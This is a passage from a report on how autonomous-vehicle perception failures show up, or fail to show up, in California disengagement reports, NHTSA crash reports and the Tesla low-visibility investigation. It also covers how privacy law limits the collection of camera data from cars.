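Better software for reading the reports cannot solve the main problem, because it cannot recover what was on the road if the entry never mentioned it. Khan and colleagues tested whether a large language model could sort the 2023 entries into their categories. It matched the human reviewers on about 95% of entries but on only 74% to 78% of the distinct descriptions, because a common phrase sorted correctly counts once for every entry that repeats it.

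### What an entry leaves out

Waymo attributed 20 of the 124 disengagements in its 2016 filing to a "perception discrepancy". Three of the filing's entries show how little an engineer outside the company could do with them.

| Entry | What it identifies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Disengage for a perception discrepancy" (January 2016) | The component | The object, the type of error and the circumstances |
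| "Disengage for weather conditions during testing" (December 2015) | A broad circumstance | The kind of weather, and whether the software made an error at all |
| "Disengage for unwanted maneuver of the vehicle" (January 2016) | The car's behaviour | The component responsible, and the circumstances |

"Perception discrepancy" indicates which part of the software produced the wrong output, but not the triggering condition. The label covers a missed pedestrian, a ghost object and a lorry labelled as a car. Consumer Watchdog's *Why Self-Driving Cars Fail*, which summarises Google's report for the previous year, describes a case in which the car sensed overhanging branches as an obstacle. The branches are a possible triggering condition that the label alone would not reveal.

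To act on that entry, engineers would need the sensor data and the software's detections from the seconds before the takeover, which would show that the car had reported an obstacle where there were only branches. They would also need data from other drives under branches, including ones without an error, to find out whether the height of the branches, the wind or the light caused the error. Finally, they would need the scene itself to test a fix.

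Waymo had more information about each driver takeover than the one line the public received. Its cars automatically recorded the circumstances, and its engineers also had the driver's comments. They could replay the event in a simulator and create thousands of variations with different speeds, angles and timing.

The rule listed weather, road surface, construction, emergencies and collisions among the facts to describe, but Khan and colleagues found no clear reference to weather or emergency vehicles in the 2022 and 2023 descriptions. Only about 1% of known causes were outside the automated system, such as a construction zone or another driver's illegal manoeuvre.

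*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a small field test with fuller records. The team drove a Volkswagen van with open-source software for 236 km on a suburban route. They recorded the main inputs and outputs of each software module, and an expert reviewed the scene leading up to each of the 30 disengagements.

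Perception caused 12 of the 30 disengagements. In eight cases the software lost an object it had been tracking, and in four it misread a traffic light. The logs showed that another six were unnecessary because the van was driving safely and legally. Disengagements therefore had a precision of 40% as a label for perception failure, compared with roughly 7% to 12% for the Porsche commuters' interventions. The van ran a prototype, and the count excluded planned exits from automated mode.

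In one case, a bus ahead of the van disappeared from the list of objects, and the planner accelerated towards it. A company might have accurately reported this as either a perception discrepancy or an unwanted manoeuvre, but the logs connect the two. Seegert and colleagues had the logs and the source code, and they found the output insufficiency. However, they do not report the triggering condition, which is whatever about the bus or the scene made the software lose it.

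The team could also count successes. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. California's reports gave the miles driven but not the number of traffic lights, cyclists or construction zones encountered, so nobody could calculate a failure rate for any of these conditions from them.

### Why company rates could not be compared

Newspapers and enthusiasts used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The ranking depended on what each company chose to count.

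Waymo reported 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles for 2016. Its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, but it classed most of these events as routine. It used its simulator to judge which driver takeovers mattered for safety, and according to Khan and colleagues it disregarded those where nothing bad would have happened if the driver had not taken over. If Waymo had counted, say, 5,000 exits from automated mode over its 635,868 miles, its rate would have been 7.9 per thousand miles, about 40 times as high.

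In July 2018, partway through a reporting period, Apple stopped counting every takeover and began counting only "important" disengagements, those that might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. Its reported rate fell from more than one disengagement per mile to about one per 2,000 miles. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called Apple's total "absolutely ridiculous" and described disengagements as a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

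The DMV described the rule inconsistently. When it adopted the original definition, it explained that companies should not report "each common or routine disengagement", as quoted by Waymo. In 2026, the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* described the same requirement as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Companies could have found support for either reading in the DMV's explanations.

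In 2023 Waymo's published disengagement rate was 0.0001 per mile and the supplier Bosch's was 0.41, according to Baş Kaman and Yücel. Waymo had 135 test cars and Bosch had two. A company testing new software on difficult streets should expect more takeovers than one repeating an easy route, whatever the quality of its perception. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude that a lower count does not show that a system is safer unless the definitions, opportunities for failure and driving conditions also match.

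Even within one company, a falling disengagement rate can be a poor measure of progress in perception. Waymo's overall rate fell by 75% between its first two reports, from 0.80 to 0.20 per thousand miles. Failures that the car detected itself, such as a broken connection or an odd sensor reading, accounted for nearly all of the improvement, falling from 0.64 to 0.07. Takeovers by drivers, the category that contains the perception discrepancies, fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13.

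### The case for the reports

Baş Kaman and Yücel defend the reports, treating disengagements as an objective indicator of reliability that helps developers and regulators find weaknesses. They also cite Khattak and colleagues' analysis of 1,758 disengagements, which found strong links between disengagements and crashes.

The reports are hard to accept as "objective" because each company applied its own definition. But they covered every company testing in the state and included failures that caused no crash, which most other public records omit. They showed that perception was a recurrent problem across very different systems. Lin and colleagues strongly criticize comparisons between companies but accept that the data are useful for monitoring. The DMV also maintained that it meant the reports to describe each company's activity, not to compare companies.

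Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi (2025), in *Automated vehicles' safety*, found that disengagements with technological and environmental causes had increased over time in the reports, while those with human causes had decreased. They take this as a sign that companies were testing in more complex situations. That is plausible, though changes in wording and in which companies were testing could produce the same pattern.

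Publishing the counts may also have done harm. Waymo wrote that its aim in testing was to gather data safely, not to minimise disengagements, and it told drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt. A public ranking rewards companies for reporting fewer disengagements. If drivers hesitate to take over, the company loses evidence of unknown conditions, and the test becomes more dangerous.

### The rules approved on 28 April 2026

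California replaced its disengagement reporting requirement as part of a larger revision of its autonomous vehicle regulations, which the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) on the day the revision was approved. The DMV wrote in its statement of reasons that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies had lobbied for the change, collectively opposing an expansion of disengagement reporting and arguing that other measures were more directly connected with safety.

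Several records take its place. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who must submit each one and when.

| Record | Which cars | Start in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | All | 28 April |
| Notices of noncompliance | All | 1 July |
| Hard braking | Test cars, with or without a driver | 26 August, then monthly |
| System failures | Test cars with a driver; deployed Level 3 cars | 26 August for test cars; first quarterly report by 30 September for deployed cars |
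| Immobilisations | Driverless test cars; deployed Level 4 and 5 cars | As for system failures |
| Miles driven | All | As for system failures |

A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company with test drivers reports a system failure only if a driver takes over in response. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops and a person has to intervene, on the spot or remotely. Police officers can issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a car apparently break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority.

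As California DMV described the proposal in February 2026, braking meets the threshold if the car decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s of speed, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A car braking at just over 5 m/s² needs about 0.6 seconds to lose 3 m/s, while a car braking at 6 m/s² needs half a second.

### Will the new records reveal more about perception?

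The record of system failures could be less informative than the old reports. A car that misses a pedestrian because it never learned to recognise the person's posture has not malfunctioned, at least in the ISO 26262 sense. If the test driver brakes, one company could reasonably argue that there was no "malfunction or degradation" to report, while another might report it. In the 2021 data of Fu and colleagues, 14% of disengagements came from faults, which would clearly qualify, and 69% came from insufficiencies, which might not. If companies read the term narrowly, most perception failures would be missing from the public record.

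Hard braking is more promising because the threshold is the same for every company and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the cause. If a test car on a 45 mph road brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second because of a ghost object, the event counts even if the object vanishes before the driver can react. Braking after a late detection can also cross the threshold.

The speed limit condition excludes many of the places where cars encounter pedestrians. In the earlier example of late detection, a car travelling at 22 mph first detected a pedestrian at 15 m and had to brake at 5 m/s². On a street with a 25 mph limit, that event would not be reportable however hard the car braked. Hard-braking reports also miss cars that never detect the pedestrian, because those cars do not brake. The reporting requirement does not apply to deployed cars, so commercial services are exempt from the most objective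 of the new measures.

The reports may also contain little information about why a car braked, so readers may be unable to distinguish braking for a child from braking for a plastic bag. The DMV proposed requiring companies that applied to extend their driverless testing to describe everything that contributed to each braking event and what they had done about it. It withdrew this requirement because the work would be manual and labour-intensive, though it can still ask about individual incidents.

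Immobilisations, like requests for remote assistance, can point to scenes that the software could not resolve, but they do not reveal errors it made with confidence. However, the new reports also cover deployed cars and their mileage, so outsiders can calculate rates per mile for commercial service, which the old system did not allow.

The notices of noncompliance depend least on the car's own perception, because a police officer can see a robotaxi pass a stopped school bus or enter a closed lane even when the software registers nothing unusual. But officers see only a small part of the driving, and a notice records only the violation. The company must still work out from its logs whether the car failed to detect the stop arm or detected it and drove on.

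## Federal crash reports and the Tesla low-visibility investigation

Unlike California's disengagement reports, which covered test cars in one state, federal crash reports cover the whole country and include Level 2 systems. NHTSA has collected them since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. In October 2024, four of these reports led the agency to investigate how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in glare, fog and dust.

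### Who reports, and which crashes

The order applies only to the manufacturers, developers and operators it lists, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Car owners and independent dealers have no duty to report. A company must report a crash if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it, and if the outcome meets one of these thresholds:

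| Outcome | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a strike on a vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or object | No report |

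The deadlines start when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts.

NHTSA chose a 30-second window to allow for the handover between the system and the driver, and for drivers who are confused about which of them is in control. For example, a car might drive into fog, warn the driver and switch the system off, and the driver might hit a stopped vehicle eight seconds later. A perception failure may have contributed to that crash even though the driver was steering at impact. The window also includes crashes unrelated to the system, such as one in which the driver takes over and runs a red light 25 seconds later.

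A crash requires a physical impact, so the order doesn't cover near misses or traffic violations. None of the 12 school-bus citations that preceded Waymo's 2025 recall involved a collision, so the order did not require Waymo to report them.

### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, gave companies five days instead of one to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. Companies previously had to update these reports after ten days, but now do so only when they receive new information. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), written for NHTSA, explains that the agency often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The amendment also shortened the form, ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and largely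 ended separate reports of one crash by several companies.

The order no longer requires companies to report every minor crash of an automated driving system, which is the change that matters most for perception. One example in Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) is a crash in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or other serious consequence. NHTSA wanted to exclude crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, but the exemption also covers a robotaxi that brakes for an object that isn't there and is lightly hit from behind.

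The number of lost reports may be small. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, points out that even a minor bump can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car with automated driving sensors.

### The dispute over renewal

NHTSA needs periodic approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the reports. In May 2026 the agency asked to keep collecting them for another three years under the current rules, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

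Most of the 14 comments on the proposal supported an extension. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, supported it but objected to the rule on notice. It argued that a company can avoid learning about crashes by not collecting the relevant data. Its example is Ford, which collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post. It learned of another fatal crash in Philadelphia a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its cars to be required to identify and report crashes.

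The carmakers' alliance opposed continuing the order in its current form. It asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems, arguing that the driver remains in control and that NHTSA would still receive owners' complaints and the "early warning" reports that manufacturers file about all kinds of vehicles. NHTSA refused, saying it had used Level 2 reports in many investigations.

The alliance also proposed replacing the 30-second window with the five seconds used in a United Nations rule on driver assistance. The shorter window would exclude the fog example above, in which the driver had been steering for eight seconds. The alliance's complaint about workload is more persuasive, because companies must check many crashes that turn out not to qualify, in addition to filing the roughly 3,700 Level 2 crash reports NHTSA expects each year, and Level 2 features are spreading quickly.

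### Limits that NHTSA acknowledges

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns against treating the reports as a representative sample of crashes. One reason is that companies differ widely in how much data their cars record and transmit. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One learns of 95 from data its cars transmit, while the other relies on owners to report them and learns of 20. The first appears almost five times as dangerous, although both had the same number of crashes.

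One crash can also appear several times because companies file updates and two companies may have different information about it. NHTSA adds an identifier that links reports of the same crash, but it can be missing or wrong if, for example, a company enters the vehicle's identification number incorrectly.

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. In the 2026 notice, NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and declines to require reports of mileage or near misses. The agency prefers to request mileage when it investigates a particular company.

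Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. NHTSA can read these fields, but the public sees a redaction. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons. A ghost object, a planning error or the driver could make a car stop in traffic, and an outsider cannot tell which of these happened.

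### Which fields could reveal a perception failure

None of the fields that NHTSA lists records what the software detected, so a reader has to infer a perception failure from the circumstances. The most useful fields for this are often ones that companies can redact.

| Field | Possible clue | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Object struck | Repeated crashes into the same kind of object | The software may have detected it and responded badly |
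| Movement before the crash | The car continued straight towards an obstacle | A planning error can look the same |
| Software version | A cluster of crashes after an update | Companies can redact it |
| Within intended conditions or not | A crash in conditions the system was supposed to handle | Companies can redact it |
| Narrative | Glare, fog, missing alerts or late braking | Companies can redact it, and the first version may be incomplete |
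| Data availability | Whether logs or video may exist for a follow-up | The data themselves are not in the report |

Of these fields, only the narrative has room for a condition that the form's designers did not anticipate, such as a new kind of object or an odd reflection. Someone at the company has to mention the condition, and someone at NHTSA has to notice that several reports share it. Roach estimates that most reports take an analyst about 15 minutes, which is enough time to spot "sun glare" in a narrative but not to reconstruct a crash.

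### Four reports, then nine crashes

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, after identifying four reports of Teslas crashing with Full Self-Driving engaged. Each car crashed after entering an area of poor visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives the number of vehicles with the software as about 2.4 million.

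When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software that NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. The software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Glare, fog and dust were therefore known triggering conditions, and the investigation concerns whether the protection against them works.

In 2024 NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. As it learned more, it revised that description, and by 2026 the alleged defect was a failure to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. The later description involves two functional insufficiencies. The cameras perform poorly in glare or dust, and the software doesn't always detect this. Without a warning, the driver has little reason to suspect a problem.

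| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using Full Self-Driving is in a fatal crash in poor visibility |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to the degradation detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens the investigation with four crash reports |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the investigation, now with nine crashes |
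| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 questions |

NHTSA received the report of the fatal crash seven months after it happened. The reporting deadline depended on when Tesla had notice of the crash, so the delay does not prove that the company broke the rules. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's compliance with the order after finding numerous other reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

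Tesla started work on the update the day after it submitted the report. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the work, though Tesla may have known about the weakness before the crash.

In March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, which must precede a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of additional crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA found these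 clear perception failures in Tesla's answers, not in the initial crash reports.

The same summary lists reports under the order or the media as the source for seven of the nine crashes, and Tesla as the source for the other two. None came from owners' complaints or early warning reports, the two sources that the carmakers' alliance considered adequate for Level 2. This is only one investigation, but without the order NHTSA might not have opened it.

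### Would the update have helped?

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them had it been installed at the time. "Affected" is a weak claim, since an earlier warning does not guarantee that the driver would have avoided the crash. The sample is also so small that, even if it were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%.

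In its notice opening the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA raises concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The notice covers about 3.2 million vehicles, including newer model years, and lists six more recent incidents to analyse. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

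### Crashes that Tesla could not identify consistently

The most important finding for anyone who relies on fleet data is Tesla's statement to NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with Full Self-Driving engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it was examining.

Counting crashes is harder for Tesla than collecting pictures of half-hidden stop signs, which it can request from its fleet and receive by the tens of thousands. Those searches are for new examples of something a classifier can recognise, and they succeed even if they miss most of them, whereas a crash count has to be nearly complete. For each impact, Tesla needs to know whether the system was on, which version was running and what the visibility was like, and it has to record all of this in the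 same way over several years of changing software.

A search for poor-visibility crashes that relies on the car having reported degraded cameras would miss those in which the degradation detection system failed, which are the ones NHTSA wants to find. NHTSA does not describe Tesla's limitations in enough detail to tell whether crashes were missed this way. Its definition of a relevant crash guards against this by including crashes where anyone identified poor visibility afterwards or a consumer alleged it.

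The number of missing crashes is unknown, but a second list of crashes would allow a rough estimate. Suppose Tesla's records contain nine relevant crashes, police records contain six, and three appear in both. Tesla's records then include half of the crashes known to the police. If they also include half of all relevant crashes, the total is about 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18. The true number would probably be higher, because a serious crash is more likely than a minor one to appear on both lists. NHTSA already compares crash reports with police reports, news stories and complaints to check that companies report what they should.

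### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows how much information the agency needed beyond the crash reports. Question 7 covers every version of Tesla's approach to detecting objects and events since 2020. Tesla must describe the conditions that weaken the system, those the system recognises but continues to drive in, and those in which it hands control to the driver. For handovers, NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first appears, and how long it then takes to warn the driver and switch off.

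In the last part of the question, NHTSA asks which conditions of reduced visibility the system "cannot recognize". Tesla can answer only with conditions it has already found, so NHTSA could learn about weaknesses that Tesla knows of, but not about unknown hazardous scenarios. To find those, Tesla would need evidence that doesn't depend on the degradation detection system, such as crashes without a warning or footage that people have checked for poor visibility.

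In Question 15, NHTSA requests some of that evidence. It asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data Tesla used to train and test two versions of the system, and how often each version missed degraded visibility or reported it wrongly. The number of examples matters as much as the error rate. If a test set contained only 12 images of dust and the system recognised all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

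NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether the company's changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility made the system miss more. The agency requests everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. It also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

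### From crash reports to rates and causes

Four reports of crashes in low visibility were enough for NHTSA to open an inquiry, but calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its mileage in each month since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and by whether Full Self-Driving, another assistance feature or the driver was in control. It did not ask for a breakdown by visibility, and Tesla has said elsewhere that it cannot directly produce one for fleet-wide data.

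The missing figure for miles driven in low visibility could greatly change the estimated crash rate. Suppose cars using the system had nine low-visibility crashes in 900 million miles, or one per 100 million miles. If only 1% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, the rate in those conditions would be one per million miles. To judge the system, NHTSA would also need to know how often people crash when they drive themselves in the same conditions.

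Finding the cause requires the cars' own records. If a report mentions sun glare, the glare may have blinded the cameras, the driver or both. For each crash, NHTSA has therefore requested the video, the vehicle logs, the path the software planned and the timing of any alerts. With these, engineers could check whether the software detected the vehicle ahead and lost it when the sun came into view. They could then replay the scene with the updated software, which would give better evidence of the update's effect than Tesla's statement that it may have affected three crashes.

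### Tesla's reply and the state of the investigation

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the requests for crash records and for "Radar Saves Us". Answers to the questions about unrecognised conditions, mileage and training data were still due on 12 August.

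By early December 2026, no reply from Tesla appeared to be public, and NHTSA had apparently neither closed the investigation nor obtained a recall. Even a published reply may contain little. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA had asked Tesla 21 questions about its new Cybercab in a separate inquiry, and that the public version of the company's response contained no information. If Tesla requests the same confidentiality here, NHTSA could learn why the software lost track of the vehicles ahead, but other developers might be unable to check their own systems for the same weakness.

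## Privacy law and the collection of camera data from cars

NHTSA has asked Tesla for video of each low-visibility crash, but Tesla can supply only what the cars saved. Likewise, engineers searching for unknown causes of failure can study a condition they did not anticipate only if raw video of it still exists. Privacy law pushes companies to keep less video. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to state a specific purpose for collecting personal data, including recognisable faces and number plates. The company may collect only what that purpose needs, and must delete the data when it no longer needs them.

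A purpose such as "improving pedestrian detection" is easy to state in advance, but the need for a particular clip is harder to show, because nobody searching for unknown conditions knows which clips will matter.

### Tesla's garage videos and parked cars

*Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, 2023), a Reuters investigation, reports that Teslas on Autopilot had trouble with shadows and objects such as garden hoses when backing out of garages. Tesla had staff label objects in videos recorded inside customers' garages, and the problem was eventually solved. A list of triggering conditions drawn up in advance could easily omit a garden hose. But the search conflicted with privacy, because staff who viewed images from in and around customers' homes also saw laundry, children and "scenes of intimacy".

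Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that groups of staff had privately shared customers' clips between 2019 and 2022. One clip showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Engineers looking for perception failures would need clips like that one, so a company can't avoid the privacy risk by uploading only harmless footage. Tesla's privacy notice described camera recordings as anonymous, but seven former employees said the software they used at work could show where a clip was recorded. Reuters could not obtain any of the clips or establish how widespread the sharing was, and some former employees said the only sharing they had seen was for work.

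A Tesla owner sued soon after the report, and a judge sent the case to arbitration, according to XM's *US judge says Tesla privacy case belongs in arbitration, not court*. Tesla's lawyers responded that owners can use the car's touchscreen to turn off camera data collection.

The Dutch Personal Data Authority investigated Tesla's Sentry Mode, which uses a parked car's cameras to guard against theft and vandalism. When an owner switched it on, four cameras filmed continuously and the car kept an hour of footage, according to the authority's *Tesla makes camera settings more privacy-friendly after AP investigates* (2023). During the investigation, Tesla changed the feature so that it responds only when somebody touches the car, and by default it sends the owner a message without filming. If the owner enables filming, the headlights signal this to passers-by, and the car stores one minute of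 footage by default and ten at most.

The Dutch regulator did not fine Tesla over Sentry Mode because it considered the car's owner, not Tesla, legally responsible for the footage. Enforcement Tracker's *Owner of a Tesla Car* reports that the Austrian regulator fined a Tesla owner €600 in September 2025 over cameras that filmed people both while the car was in use and while it was parked. JD Supra's *Tesla's Sentry Mode is a privacy violation on wheels* argues that Tesla could share responsibility because it provides Sentry Mode and uses the recordings to train AI or improve safety. The Dutch regulator, however, found that the footage stayed in the car and could not be shared with Tesla.

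The Dutch decision therefore doesn't settle who is responsible for clips that cars upload for development. Carmakers generally accept responsibility for processing connected with their cameras, according to *Compte rendu du deuxième atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées* (2025), the minutes of a workshop held by the CNIL, France's data-protection regulator.

### European rules for owners and passers-by

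The ePrivacy Directive applies to connected cars as it does to smartphones, so a company usually needs the user's consent before it reads data stored in the car. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how this requirement works with the GDPR in its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). Consent must be specific, separate from the contract to buy the car, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company doesn't need consent for data strictly needed to provide an online service the user has requested, such as navigation, but a search for perception failures would be hard to fit into that exception.

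The guidelines also generally require a company that collected data with consent for one purpose to get new consent before using it for another. The company cannot simply argue that the two purposes are compatible. On this reading, if clips were collected to diagnose a faulty camera, engineers would need new consent to search them for unusual pedestrians, unless the original consent covered that as well.

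A car's owner cannot consent to filming on behalf of pedestrians. The guidelines leave the filming of public places to national law. In *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment*, Talus (2025), writing as the EDPB's chair, acknowledges that differences between national laws make full consistency harder to achieve. Most companies at the French workshop relied on "legitimate interest", a GDPR basis that does not require consent. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people filmed do not outweigh it.

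People also have a right to know that a company is processing their data, but it is difficult to inform them from a moving car. In the CNIL's *Compte rendu du troisième atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées* (2025), carmakers told the regulator that they cannot flash the headlights whenever a camera activates, and that stickers would be hard to see and might fall off. No carmaker had yet received a request specifically about camera images, possibly because people do not object to the filming or do not know about it.

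One carmaker at that workshop said that test vehicles film the road continuously for research and may carry large labels, while the cameras in customers' cars are not meant to record all the time. Continuous video is therefore easiest to get from small test fleets, although finding rare conditions requires the mileage of large fleets.

Data that reveal traffic offences are a further obstacle. EDPB's *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), a summary of the guidelines, states that processing such data outside the vehicle is generally forbidden. Its examples are crossing a white line and speed combined with location. Yet a clip of a car crossing a line because perception misread the road markings would be valuable evidence, and engineers would also want the car's speed and location. Location data are also sensitive because they can reveal where somebody lives or worships. France's regulator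 published separate recommendations on them on 30 June 2026, according to LPA Law's *Utilisation des données de localisation des véhicules connectés* (2026).

### The proposed rule on AI development

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems with personal data, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their version would let companies rely on legitimate interest, without consent, to develop and operate AI, but it is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

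Carmakers already rely on legitimate interest, so the change would mainly give them legal certainty. It would not by itself remove the separate requirement for consent to read data from the car, although the package would also amend the ePrivacy Directive. Companies would still have to treat number plates and faces as personal data. The member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

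### China and the United States

China's provisions on automotive data security, in force since October 2021, regulate the video more directly. They encourage companies to process data inside the car and to collect nothing by default. If a car films people outside it for driving safety and the company cannot obtain their consent, it must anonymise the images before sending them out of the car, for instance by deleting them or masking faces. Video from outside the car that contains faces or number plates counts as "important data", which companies must store in China and may export only after a security assessment.

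A foreign carmaker may therefore be unable to search its Chinese and European clips together. If an unusual condition appears once in each collection, the company may not realise that it has happened twice.

The leading US case concerns data on drivers' location and behaviour, not video. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar, which it had accused of collecting and selling this data without informed consent. The order bars the companies from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, they must also obtain drivers' express consent to collect connected-vehicle data, with some exceptions.

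The behaviour data included hard braking, which can trigger an upload but which an insurer may treat as a sign of a risky driver. Owners who fear that insurers will see their data have a reason to refuse uploads, and owners who agree may drive in different places and conditions from those who refuse.

### Blurring faces and number plates

Carmakers at the French workshops said that blurring could bias their algorithms and make them less effective, but the minutes contain no measurements of either effect. According to the CNIL's *Compte rendu du quatrième atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées* (2025), they also said that doing the blurring in the car is impractical, both because of the cost and computing power required and because driver assistance software has not been trained on anonymised images. The lack of such training need not rule out blurring, because a car could drive using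 the original image and blur only the copy it uploads, although this would still require computing power.

Published experiments suggest that blurring faces can have little effect on average accuracy. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022), Yang, Yau and colleagues obscured the faces in a large collection of everyday photographs and trained image classifiers on the result. Overall accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. The classifiers were tested mostly on recognizing things other than people, so the experiment provides little evidence about pedestrians.

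In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) tested how anonymizing training images affects the detection of people and other objects, including in street scenes. Conventional methods such as blurring reduced performance substantially, particularly when they covered the whole body. Replacing faces with realistic artificial ones caused only a minimal drop.

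As with auto-labels, average performance can stay good despite a large loss on rare cases. If people in an unusual posture make up 0.1% of pedestrians, and training on blurred images lowers the hit rate for them from 60% to 30%, that loss lowers the overall hit rate by only 0.03 percentage points.

Software that blurs faces must first find them. It may miss the same unusual people that the car's perception misses, such as somebody lying in the road, and so leave the most sensitive images unprotected. It may also blur something that isn't a face and hide the odd object that confused the car. A detector may learn to associate blurred patches with people, in which case its score on a blurred test set would overstate how well it detects pedestrians on real roads, whose faces aren't blurred.

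### Collecting less, or keeping it in the car

One carmaker told the French regulator that it collects data only after specific triggering events, and only in campaigns limited in time and in the number of vehicles. It shortens the clips as much as possible and deletes them from the car after transmission. The limits on time and number of vehicles reduce the chance of encountering a rare condition. The table uses the earlier formula and assumes that each car drives 30 miles a day for 30 days.

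| Average distance between encounters | 10,000 cars (9 million miles) | 1 million cars (900 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 100 million miles | 9% | over 99.9% |
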